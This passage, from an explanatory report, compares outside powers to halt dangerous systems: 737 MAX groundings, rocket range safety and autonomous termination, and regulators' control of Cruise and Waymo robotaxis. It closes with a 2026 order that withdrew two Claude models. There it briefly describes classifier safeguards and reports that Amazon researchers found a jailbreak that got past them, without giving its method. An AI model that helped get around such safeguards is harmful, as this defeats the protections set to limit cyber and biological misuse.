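| 12 | United States | Declines to ground | No systemic performance problems in its review |
| 13 | Canada | Closes its airspace to the type | Satellite tracks show similar flight paths |
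| 13 | United States | Grounds the aircraft | Better satellite data and wreckage from the crash site |

China grounded the model a day after the crash, before anyone had read the flight recorders. It had limited evidence, but the evidence had some value because new airliners very rarely crash and two of this model had crashed in under five months. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also grounded the model because it could not rule out a shared cause. The FAA wanted evidence that the causes were connected. It found that evidence in the satellite tracks and in a part from the wreckage that showed the tail had been set to push the nose down.

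The FAA had the most information and acted last. It had certified the aircraft and knew about MCAS. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, its analysts had estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, relying on pilots to follow the procedure it had just reminded them of. The Ethiopian crash was a reason to doubt that plan even before anyone knew its exact cause.

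The FAA also had more to lose by admitting a mistake, because it had approved the design after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The Chinese regulator had no such approval to defend, but China was in a trade dispute with the United States, so its motives were also open to question. The early groundings were valuable because other regulators could act without waiting for the one closest to the manufacturer. This independence would also let one overcautious regulator ground a sound aircraft in its own airspace, but airlines elsewhere could keep flying it.

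### The conditions for return

The FAA's order in March 2019 grounded the MAX pending further investigation and set no condition for its return. Working out those conditions took 20 months. On 18 November 2020 the agency lifted the order, but each aircraft had to meet several requirements before it could carry passengers:

- New software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree by too much.
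- MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never so strongly that the pilots can't overcome it by pulling the column.
- An alert tells the pilots when the sensors disagree.
- Airlines separate some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers.
- Pilots complete new training, including time in a simulator, and receive revised emergency procedures.

The first two changes bring MCAS much closer to Auto GCAS. It now activates only when two sources of evidence agree, and the pilots can overpower it. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each newly built MAX.

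Other regulators made their own decisions after the United States cleared the aircraft to fly again. EASA let it return in January 2021 and added a procedure for silencing a false stall warning, which had distracted the crews in both crashes. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. A regulator that grounds an aircraft on its own can also keep it grounded after others clear it, and an airline has little chance of proving that an extra year of caution was unnecessary.

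### Proposals after Germanwings

On 24 March 2015, the copilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend. The Airbus A320 hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The autopilot and the cockpit door both worked as intended. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep attackers out, and the door prevented the captain from getting back in.

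Three weeks later Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, head of the German air traffic control agency, urged the industry to develop a way for ground staff to take over an airliner in an emergency and land it. He said drones showed the technology existed, but cautioned that it was complex, would need certification and was "something for the next decade" (Bloomberg, 2015). European researchers had begun work on a related system, called SOFIA, in 2005.

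*German air controllers urge remote control of planes after crash* (Huebner and Bryan, 2015) reports that pilots' unions were sceptical. The German union warned of abuse and argued that the pilots in the cockpit have all the information. The British union feared that any remote link would create a new vulnerability. NATS, the British air traffic control company, might have gained the power to control planes remotely but didn't want it, and asked who would be accountable, when staff would be allowed to use it, and whether it would attract malicious intruders.

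Leeham News' *Pontifications*, a column on the aviation business, points out that taking over airliners from the ground would also require pilots qualified on each type. It cites Air France flight 447, which fell from cruising height into the Atlantic in three and a half minutes in 2009. In that time, a pilot on the ground would have had to notice the problem, take control and work out what the crew had missed.

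The argument that pilots know most is weakest in a case like Germanwings, where the pilot with the information was the danger. Controllers called repeatedly without getting an answer during the descent, which lasted about ten minutes and might have left enough time for a takeover. But a crew whose cabin has lost pressure also descends quickly and may be too busy to reply, and taking the controls from them could turn a manageable emergency into a crash.

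A system meant to stop a murderous pilot must be one the pilot can't turn off. Auto GCAS would not have stopped the Germanwings copilot, because he could have turned it off. But if pilots couldn't turn off a ground takeover system, honest crews would have no defence against a mistaken controller, a software fault or a hacker. Deliberate crashes by airline pilots are very rare, so even a small rate of wrongful takeovers across tens of millions of flights a year could kill more people than the system saved. Onboard terrain protection would avoid the radio link, but it would still need to be nearly free of false alarms before it made sense to remove the off switch.

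Airlines have not adopted systems for taking control of a plane from the ground. In 2015, Travelweek's *Aviation safety experts weigh ground functions to override pilots following Germanwings crash* described this as a smaller step than removing pilots altogether, which it said was decades away, if it ever happened. The closest system in service is probably Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020 for small aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport and lands the plane. It takes no commands from the ground, and a pilot who recovers can switch it off.

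After the Germanwings crash, regulators and airlines concentrated on the people in the cockpit. European airlines quickly began requiring two people there at all times, so that nobody could lock everyone else out. In 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let airlines decide. Reuters' *E.U. body urges psych tests for pilots after Germanwings crash* (2015) reported in July that a European body had also called for psychological testing of pilots. European rules now require airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying passengers.

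## Rocket safety officers who can destroy the vehicle

US launch sites have long had safety officers who can destroy a rocket in flight, even if the company that launched it objects. The officer can end the flight by firing explosive charges that split the propellant tanks or by shutting down the engines. Both actions are irreversible, and the officer can't steer the rocket or bring it back.

A launched rocket has no safe state to return to, because it will fall to Earth if its engines stop before it reaches orbit. Range safety, which protects people from rockets launched at a test range, therefore mostly means controlling where the pieces land.

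### The officer and the launch team

Companies use the military ranges at Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California by agreement. Space Systems Command (2022), the part of the US Space Force that runs both ranges, makes each range's commander responsible for keeping rockets within the safety boundaries. The mission flight control officer, who watches the flight and can send the destruct command, represents that commander, according to the doc.surf encyclopedia article *range safety*.

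The launch team has usually spent years on the flight, so if something goes wrong, it has a strong reason to wait a few more seconds in the hope that the fault will correct itself. The people under the flight path gain little from the launch, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. An officer who works for the range loses nothing if the satellite is lost, and so is less tempted to wait.

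At Wallops, NASA's own range in Virginia, a glass wall with sliding doors separates the range safety room from mission control. *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* (Null, Daiker and colleagues, 2019) describes four officers at the safety console. One is in charge, and the others monitor the termination system, the health of the rocket, and the ships and aircraft nearby. The officers often have only seconds to decide whether to terminate the flight, and their screens show the rocket's present position and its instantaneous impact point, which is where it would land if its thrust stopped at that moment.

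Cape Canaveral also separates the people who set the limits from the person who applies them. Analysts in the safety office prepare the displays and work out the limits before anything has gone wrong, while the flight control officer who applies those limits belongs to the operations group.

### Fixing the limits before flight

A rocket 50 kilometres up and moving horizontally at 2 kilometres per second would take about 100 seconds to fall and would land about 200 kilometres ahead, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. This impact point keeps moving while the engines burn. Analysts model the ways a flight could go wrong and draw lines on the map that the impact point must not cross.

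Each line has to be short of the area it protects, because a destruct command takes time to work. If the impact point is moving at 5 kilometres per second and the rocket keeps thrusting for 3 seconds after the impact point crosses the line, that point travels another 15 kilometres. The analysts must also allow for wind and the spread of the debris.

NASASpaceflight's *Eastern Range updates ‘Drive to 48’ launches per year status* (2019) reports that the safety team at Cape Canaveral writes flight rules and trajectory boundaries for each mission and does almost all of this work well before launch day. The range commander or a delegate approves the rules for government launches. Only the commander or vice commander may waive a requirement that affects public safety.

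The safety officer has few judgments left to make by launch day. In 2015, a Falcon 9 rocket broke up 159 seconds after launch, and the officers still sent destruct commands 70 seconds later, according to RocketSTEM's *Behind the scenes of launch control*. Their procedures required them to make sure that no remaining piece could endanger anyone.

The officer does not consider the value of the rocket and its cargo when deciding whether to destroy it, which can look wasteful. Suppose tracking fails, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the rocket is off course, and an off-course rocket would cause 0.05 casualties on average. Destroying it would prevent 0.0005 expected casualties. If the rocket cost $5 million, that is $10 billion per casualty avoided, far more than governments normally spend on safety, so an officer who was free to weigh the costs would let it fly.

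But somebody would have to produce that 1 in 100 figure within seconds, and the people who know the rocket best also want the flight to continue. Nobody could check their estimate in time. Setting the rule before launch leads to some expensive false alarms, but it avoids relying on a rushed estimate.

Officials consider mission needs when they write the rules. Space Systems Command wants an "acceptable level of safety consistent with mission needs", and federal rules allow a rocket that has strayed to continue if it can still achieve a "useful mission" within the risk limits. However, a rocket gets no extra leeway for carrying an expensive satellite.

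### The casualty limits in US law

The FAA licenses commercial launches. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), gives the safety limits in force in August 2026. In these rules, a casualty is a death or serious injury.

| Who or what is at risk | Limit for one launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, except people in aircraft | 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties |
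| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Workers at neighbouring launch operations, as a group | 2 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties |
| Any one of those workers | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| An aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being hit by dangerous debris |
| A critical asset, such as an important military facility | 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its function |

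The first limit amounts to one casualty in 10,000 launches. A 2016 FAA rule requires it to cover the combined risk from falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects.

In simplified form, the expected number of casualties from debris is

*E* = Σ *p* × *A* × *D*,

where *p* is the probability that a particular failure drops debris on a particular place, *A* is the area within which that debris would injure an unprotected person, and *D* is the number of people per unit of area. The sum runs over all the failures and places. Guidance from the FAA (2024) covers failures such as a stage that doesn't ignite or doesn't shut off.

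A hypothetical rocket's path passes near a town with 100 people per square kilometre. If the rocket fails during a particular few seconds of flight, its debris will land on the town and endanger people over 500 square metres, or 0.0005 square kilometres. The expected number of casualties from that failure is 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05. If the chance of the failure is 1 in 1,000, the expected number per launch is 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is half the public limit, so the launch meets the limit if the risks elsewhere are small enough.

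The launch still needs a way to abort the flight, because a second test considers how bad a failure would be. The conditional expected casualties, 0.05, don't depend on how likely the failure is, which makes the test useful for new rockets. If the operator has underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten, the true expected casualties per launch are 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the limit, but the 0.05 is still correct.

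An operator can skip flight abort if no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 conditional expected casualties, or if the rocket's record satisfies the FAA. Between 0.001 and 0.01, an operator that relies on flight abort needs a termination system that meets the general standards for safety-critical equipment. Above 0.01, as in the example, the system must also have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. If it works that often, and keeps debris off the town whenever it works, expected casualties there fall to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per launch. Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021) note in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development* that the current rules, unlike the older ones, don't require a flight safety system on every mission.

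Engineers can't realistically prove that reliability by testing complete systems. They would need about 3,000 successes in a row, because 0.999ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 2,995. They rely instead on careful design, analysis and component tests, which can miss a fault that appears only when the whole system operates on a real rocket.

### Rocket Lab's first Electron, 2017

Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula on 25 May 2017. The launch site was private, but the FAA had authority over the flight because the company is based in the United States, according to Spaceflight Now. Four minutes after lift-off, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, the safety officials' ground equipment lost contact with the rocket. They followed their procedures and ended the flight. The NZ Herald reports that they cut power to the engines and that the rocket broke up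 as it fell back into the atmosphere.

In a statement carried by SpaceNews, Rocket Lab said the rocket had been on course for orbit. The fault was in a contractor's device that turned radio signals into position data for the safety officials. The contractor had not switched on forward error correction, which repairs errors in received data. As a result, much of the position data was corrupt. Peter Beck, the chief executive, blamed "an incorrect tick box". Rocket Lab's own receivers did not have the problem, and it disappeared when engineers replayed the recorded signals through correctly configured equipment.

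This account comes from the company, which had an interest in showing that its rocket worked. But the FAA oversaw the investigation, and replaying the signals was a good test of the explanation.

The termination was a false alarm, but the officials were right to order it on the evidence they had. Without position data, they couldn't tell whether the rocket was on course or heading for a town. Current US rules likewise require an abort when tracking data is invalid and further flight could cross a safety limit.

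Rocket Lab's receivers were picking up good data at the time, so in principle someone could have told the officials to wait. But the officials would have had to take the operator's word within seconds, which an independent safety team is supposed to avoid. The better remedy is a second source of tracking data that the officials check before launch. It would have saved the Electron without making them slower to stop a rocket that really was off course.

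### Putting the officer's rules on board

An autonomous flight safety system uses a computer on the rocket to do the officer's job. It takes position and velocity from onboard sensors, compares them with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and triggers the termination system if the rocket breaks those limits. It doesn't need ground radar or a radio link, so a badly configured receiver on the ground can't cause it to end a flight.

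The Space Force wanted these systems mainly to launch more often. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, Colonel Mark Shoemaker of the Cape Canaveral range calls reconfiguring the ground equipment for each launch "one of the key pacing items". His chief of safety adds that the old method needs a whole room of people.

The human teams were also under strain. Null and colleagues found that managers at Wallops had cut one console position even though they expected nearly 20 staffed launches a year by 2020. The researchers saw signs of trouble with communication procedures at every range they studied. Vandenberg reported that such problems still arose in abnormal situations despite a strong training programme. The Air Force told Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg, but not Wallops, to switch to autonomous systems in 2022.

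An autonomous system also has fewer parts that can fail. Under the strictest standard, the equipment on the rocket and on the ground must each have a reliability of 0.999. If both just meet that standard and fail independently, removing the ground equipment cuts the chance of a failure from about 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

The bigger change is that, with a fully autonomous system, people make their last decision about stopping the rocket before lift-off. A flight control officer applies rules that others approved, but is there during the flight and might notice something the rules left out. Without an officer, nobody can hold back a destruct command that looks wrong or send one if the computer misses a danger.

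The outside party also has a less direct role in the flight. Under the FAA's rules, the operator works out the limits and abort rules, and the agency reviews them in the licence application. FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) describes one acceptable method but allows others. The operator must also name a safety official, who may examine every part of its flight safety work and has direct access to the mission director. The mission director must address the official's concerns but gives the final approval to proceed. The human monitor is therefore only an adviser, while the software has binding authority to end the flight.

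The FAA reviews the rules independently and in advance, when there is time to debate them. But if it approves a bad rule, the computer will apply it exactly, and there may no longer be an independent officer to catch the mistake.

### Starship, 2023 and 2025

SpaceX first launched a complete Starship, with the upper stage on top of its Super Heavy booster, from Boca Chica in Texas on 20 April 2023. Several engines failed, and the rocket climbed to about 24 miles before it lost altitude and began to tumble. Its autonomous system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay", according to a letter from the FAA (2023) to the company. Fortune (2023) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at nearly a minute.

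Tesla Oracle reproduces SpaceX's statement that all the detonators fired as expected and that the rocket broke up 237 seconds after engine ignition. If so, the computer made the correct decision and the command reached the charges, but the explosions did too little damage to break up the rocket quickly. A test that checked only whether the detonators fired would have missed this fault.

The delay did little harm because the rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico. CBS News quotes SpaceX as saying that the launch pad and surrounding area had been "cleared well in advance of the test". But Starship had reached about 1,400 miles per hour, fast enough to cover 23 miles in a minute. US rules require operators to allow for the time between a breach of an abort rule and the activation of the safety system. Operators would also need to allow for the time the rocket takes to break up. A limit that assumes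 breakup takes a few seconds could be much too close to a town if it takes a minute.

The FAA could keep Starship on the ground afterwards because the licence had covered only one launch. SpaceX's own investigation produced 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous safety system. The FAA accepted the findings and required SpaceX to show it had completed the actions tied to public safety before flying again. This gave SpaceX a clear condition for returning to flight, which airlines didn't have when the FAA first grounded the 737 MAX.

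In January 2025 a leak and fire shut down the engines of another Starship upper stage. SpaceX claimed that its safety systems worked as expected and destroyed the vehicle before it could leave its permitted path, according to Zafar's *SpaceX Spills The Beans On Starship Flight 7’s Surprising Mid-Air Explosion*. Burning debris still fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands. Less than two months later, the next upper stage spun out of control after climbing to nearly 90 miles, and people in Florida saw the wreckage overhead. Michigan Public (2025) reported that it was not immediately clear whether the self-destruct system had fired.

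### When destroying the vehicle is acceptable

Destroying a rocket soon after launch is usually acceptable because nobody is on board and the area below is empty. If the alarm is false, the company loses a rocket and perhaps a customer's satellite. The company knows the rules before it applies for a licence and can include the risk in its prices or insure against it. A missed hazard could kill people who never agreed to take part, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid missing one real hazard.

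If astronauts are on board, a false alarm can kill them. Crewed rockets usually have an escape system that pulls the capsule away, and the termination system has to give it time to work before destroying the rocket. The delay protects the crew, but meanwhile the rocket may be carrying its fuel towards a town. Officials then have to weigh the crew's lives against those of people on the ground, which they never have to do when the rocket carries only a satellite.

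The argument also weakens as the rocket flies higher and faster. Breaking up the rocket still leaves debris, which can spread over hundreds of kilometres if the breakup happens at high altitude. Officials can clear a patch of sea beside the launch site, but they can't empty every island and air route further along the path. Airliners can avoid the debris only if somebody warns their crews in time, so the rules require the operator to set up aircraft hazard areas where needed.

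US rules therefore require operators to set limits that avoid an abort when it would endanger the public more than letting the rocket continue. Late in the flight, the operator no longer has to be ready to abort to prevent a high-consequence accident if the rocket's critical readings are normal, it can still complete a useful mission, no key safety events remain, and an abort would not materially reduce the risk. From then on, letting the rocket reach orbit may be the safest course.

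## Outside authority over driverless taxis

A driverless taxi is much easier to stop than a rocket because it can brake to a standstill within seconds on almost any street. From outside the car, the company's remote staff can help it, police officers and firefighters can give orders at the scene, and a regulator can withdraw the company's permit.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the street. In December 2025, during a power cut in the same city, cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in traffic because Waymo's remote staff couldn't answer the cars' requests fast enough.

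### Remote advice and remote driving

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants the permits. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates the car in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, and may also give it a new goal or alert it that it needs to stop. If a fallen tree blocks half the street, a remote driver would steer around it, while a remote assistant might confirm that the left side is clear and let the car choose its speed and path.

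A slow connection causes fewer problems for advice than for direct commands. If an assistant's answer arrives two seconds late, the car waits two seconds longer, but a brake command that arrives two seconds late may cause a crash. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, described its staff as assistants in replies to US Senator Ed Markey, which his office published. The company said its staff add human context when a truck requests it and do not operate the vehicle.

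Both kinds of remote worker work for the operator, so neither is a third-party monitor. The table compares them with the outsiders who have had some authority in California since July 2026.

| Who | What they can do | How it reaches the car |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Advise the car, give it a new goal or prompt it to stop | The company's data link |
| Remote driver | Brake, steer and accelerate | The company's data link |
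| Police or fire crew at the scene | Have the car immobilised or moved | Through remote staff, or by hand if the car has an override |
| Local emergency official | Close an area to the whole fleet | A message to the company |
| DMV | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | An order to the company |

In 2023 San Francisco had little formal power over the robotaxi fleets. Two state agencies, the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission, share authority over them. The city had asked the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements before they expanded there, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). But the commission let Cruise and Waymo expand that August.

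### The Cruise collision, 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing near Fifth and Market Streets and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again, still on top of her.

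Engineers hired by Cruise found that the taxi had correctly tracked both the woman and the other car before the collision. But it then classified the impact as a side collision, so it tried to move to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane but did not detect this because of an error in its map. It also failed to detect that the woman was underneath it.

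Pulling over is usually right, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. California's regulations define a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and they call for companies to explain how a failing car will get clear of moving traffic where practicable. Cruise's software followed the same rule in a case where it was disastrous. The woman's safety depended on the car staying where it was until rescuers could free her, and the first stop did not ensure this because the car was still free to move.

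No outsider could have intervened in time. At 7 miles per hour a car covers about 10 feet per second, so the movement took at least two seconds, or about four if the car sped up and slowed down evenly. One remote worker saw the woman thrown onto the car's hood and another saw the car "already pulling over to the side", according to interview notes quoted in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was*. Even if the workers had understood the situation at once, they would have had almost no time to send a command.

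A rule keeping the car still after any collision with a person, until somebody had looked at the camera images, would have worked without a fast human reaction. It would have given the remote worker a veto over the car's next movement, at the expense of blocking a lane for a few minutes. The Cruise case fits a pattern that Perez found in 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which he had two language models classify. Where a stop was possible but absent, the technical means to stop the system was mostly what was missing in cases of physical harm, and the legal authority to stop it was mostly what was missing in cases of informational and economic harm.

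### What the regulator was shown

Cruise met with the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the suspension order, the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't tell them the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the missing footage, and received it on 13 October.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, gave a more favourable account. It concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full 45-second video at its meetings with officials, expecting them to notice the dragging and ask about it. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise didn't point out the dragging, although more than 100 of its employees, including people who gave the briefings, already knew about it. The firm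 found no proof that the employees intended to mislead anyone.

Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and GM. A bad connection also can't explain why Cruise left the dragging out of a written report. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise sent that report on 3 October to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, on a form that asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the report, either then or in a second report ten days after the accident. It accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the charge. Transport Topics' *Cruise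 Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that the Public Utilities Commission fined it a further $112,500.

On either account, the DMV left the meeting without knowing the most important fact about the accident. It had the authority to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road that day, but its evidence came from Cruise's own cameras and staff. A range safety officer who tracks a rocket with independent equipment doesn't have to rely on the operator for evidence.

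California has since tightened the duty to be honest, but has done less about its dependence on companies for evidence. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows a permit to be suspended if a company gives misleading information in any submission, and suspended immediately if it misrepresents the safety of its driving system. Companies must also certify that their cars record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. Those data would help show who caused a crash, but the decisive evidence at Fifth and Market was of the dragging after the collision, which a recorder that met only this minimum could have missed entirely.

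### Suspending the permits

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers without a driver and to test driverless cars. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and said it would stop its driverless operations in the city. The DMV's order allowed police to impound any cars that kept running under a suspended permit, but the DMV couldn't switch the cars off itself. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, though the suspension would stay in force while it waited.

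The suspension came 22 days after the collision and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. Cruise's omission therefore explains at most the first 11 days of the delay. The department needed time to examine the evidence, but the cars had the same faulty response to collisions throughout, and Cruise did not issue a recall to change the software until November.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date for the suspension, but the department told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. The FAA's first order grounding the 737 MAX gave airlines no such instructions. Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver at the wheel, but it never regained permission to operate without one.

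The DMV had been reluctant to use such a blunt power. Earlier in 2023, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and been involved in a collision with a fire engine. According to a California State Assembly paper, the department's only formal tool was to suspend or revoke the permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet instead. This was quick, but it depended on the cooperation of a company whose conduct was in question.

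The 2026 regulations let the DMV impose binding restrictions short of suspension. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, limit their hours, bar them from certain roads or weather conditions, or require a person on board. Normally it must give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. It therefore doesn't have to prove the cause of an accident first. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

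### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic signals across much of the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo, which had about 1,000 cars in the city, suspended service that evening.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, halting and then taking its turn. It may also ask a remote worker to confirm that going ahead is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday but sent a spike of confirmation requests. The backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. The crossing figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many cars got stuck and for how long.

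An invented example shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose that 1,000 cars are on the road and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks once in 50 minutes, which makes about 20 requests a minute, and the staff keep up easily. During the power cut, each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can release 40 cars a minute, and each of those drives for 10 minutes before it stops again, so only

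40 × 10 = 400

cars can be moving at once. The other 600 are standing in the street, each for about 15 minutes at a time.

Doubling the staff would raise the number of moving cars to 800. Halving how often each car requests help would have the same effect without more staff, but the cars would make more decisions on their own. Waymo's remedy is closer to the second option. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was rolling out a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

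Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so the staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A remote assistant who handles one car at a time may clear it to move while another car is still blocking it. Waymo eventually directed the fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring cars back to its depots in waves.

According to Hoodline (2025), city officials sharply criticised Waymo over the stalled cars. Police were already directing traffic, and the city's emergency department had advised residents to stay at home. Waymo replied that the gridlock was mainly due to the scale of the power cut and the number of dead signals. That is plausible, since human drivers also slow down at dark junctions, but it doesn't address the concern about a worse emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds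 of frozen robotaxis blocking rescue crews after an earthquake or fire. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, which remote staff may need to reach the cars.

Human confirmation would have helped after the Cruise collision but caused delays during the power cut. Collisions with pedestrians are rare and seldom involve many cars in the same hour, so a company can have a person check each one before the car moves. A power cut leaves every car needing confirmation at once, so the company has to decide beforehand what the cars will do if nobody answers. Stopping in the traffic lane may be reasonable for a single car, but it is a poor choice for a whole fleet.

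At a U.S. Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo disclosed that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. Senator Markey's office investigated and found that no other major company used overseas staff. It argued that the practice created safety, security and privacy risks. Distance may matter less for advice than for remote driving, but a connection across the Pacific adds delay and has more places where it can fail. California now requires each company to state its average and maximum delays and describe how it tested its operations with them.

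### Orders from police and fire crews since July 2026

During the power cut, California law didn't yet give city officials a standard way to order a fleet out of an area. Assembly Bill 1777, which the governor signed in 2024, created one, effective 1 July 2026. The DMV adopted the accompanying regulations on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists their emergency provisions as effective the same day as the bill's.

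The law, which FindLaw reproduces, calls the order an "emergency geofencing message". A police officer, firefighter, dispatcher or other emergency official sends the company a location, such as an address, an intersection or a set of coordinates, and states how long the closure should last. The official can extend it if necessary. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, so the official doesn't need to know how to route the cars.

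Two minutes is a short time for a company to respond, but a taxi going 25 miles per hour covers more than four-fifths of a mile in that time, so it could drive into a closed street before the company has told it to stay out. The deadline applies only to sending the direction. An earlier draft of the regulations went further, and companies objected that it exceeded the law. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department changed the wording to match the law. The final wording is fair to a company whose car can't leave because a fire engine is parked across the road, but it also lets a company meet the deadline while its cars are still in the way.

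The law has no exception that lets the company refuse because it disagrees about the danger. A ship's master can decline a shore station's instruction for safety reasons, but a taxi company needs this right much less, since a mistaken closure usually causes a detour and some late passengers.

Fake messages are a bigger concern. An official who wants to use the system notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the information needed to send messages and have them acted on. The law doesn't prescribe a password, code or call back to verify the sender, and it allows any "commonly available communication methods". Companies must certify that their cars meet industry standards for defence against false control commands, but a forged message to the company's office is a different kind of attack. A sensible company would register each agency's contacts during those 30 days, because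 two minutes leaves little time to check an unfamiliar sender.

According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company whose cars violate a closure may have its permit restricted or suspended, depending on the circumstances. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must report it to the DMV within 72 hours. Critics of the bill complained that it didn't specify what would happen after a notice. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, said that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. A record of violations could matter more if the DMV used it to reduce the size of a company's fleet.

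Officials can intervene more directly with a single car. Companies must answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. Passenger cars also need a voice link that connects people at the scene to remote staff within 30 seconds. If a car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it. California's voice-link requirement may face a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech suggests that federal vehicle rules could displace it.

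These powers would probably have helped only a little in December 2025. An order to leave the affected area would have sent cars through more dark intersections, where they would have requested more confirmations. Calls about individual cars would have gone to remote staff who already had a backlog, unless the company kept a separate team for the emergency line. Officials would have needed a way to order the whole fleet to park out of traffic and stay there, as Waymo eventually did on its own, but the new message can only direct cars to leave or avoid an area.

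## Government orders to halt an AI model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from all users worldwide. The order had a wider reach than California's new closure messages, which took effect less than three weeks later and can clear driverless taxis from a few streets.

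### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of trusted organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each request. The classifiers diverted requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

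Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. The hours in the table come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the later dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| When (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells administration officials about the jailbreak |
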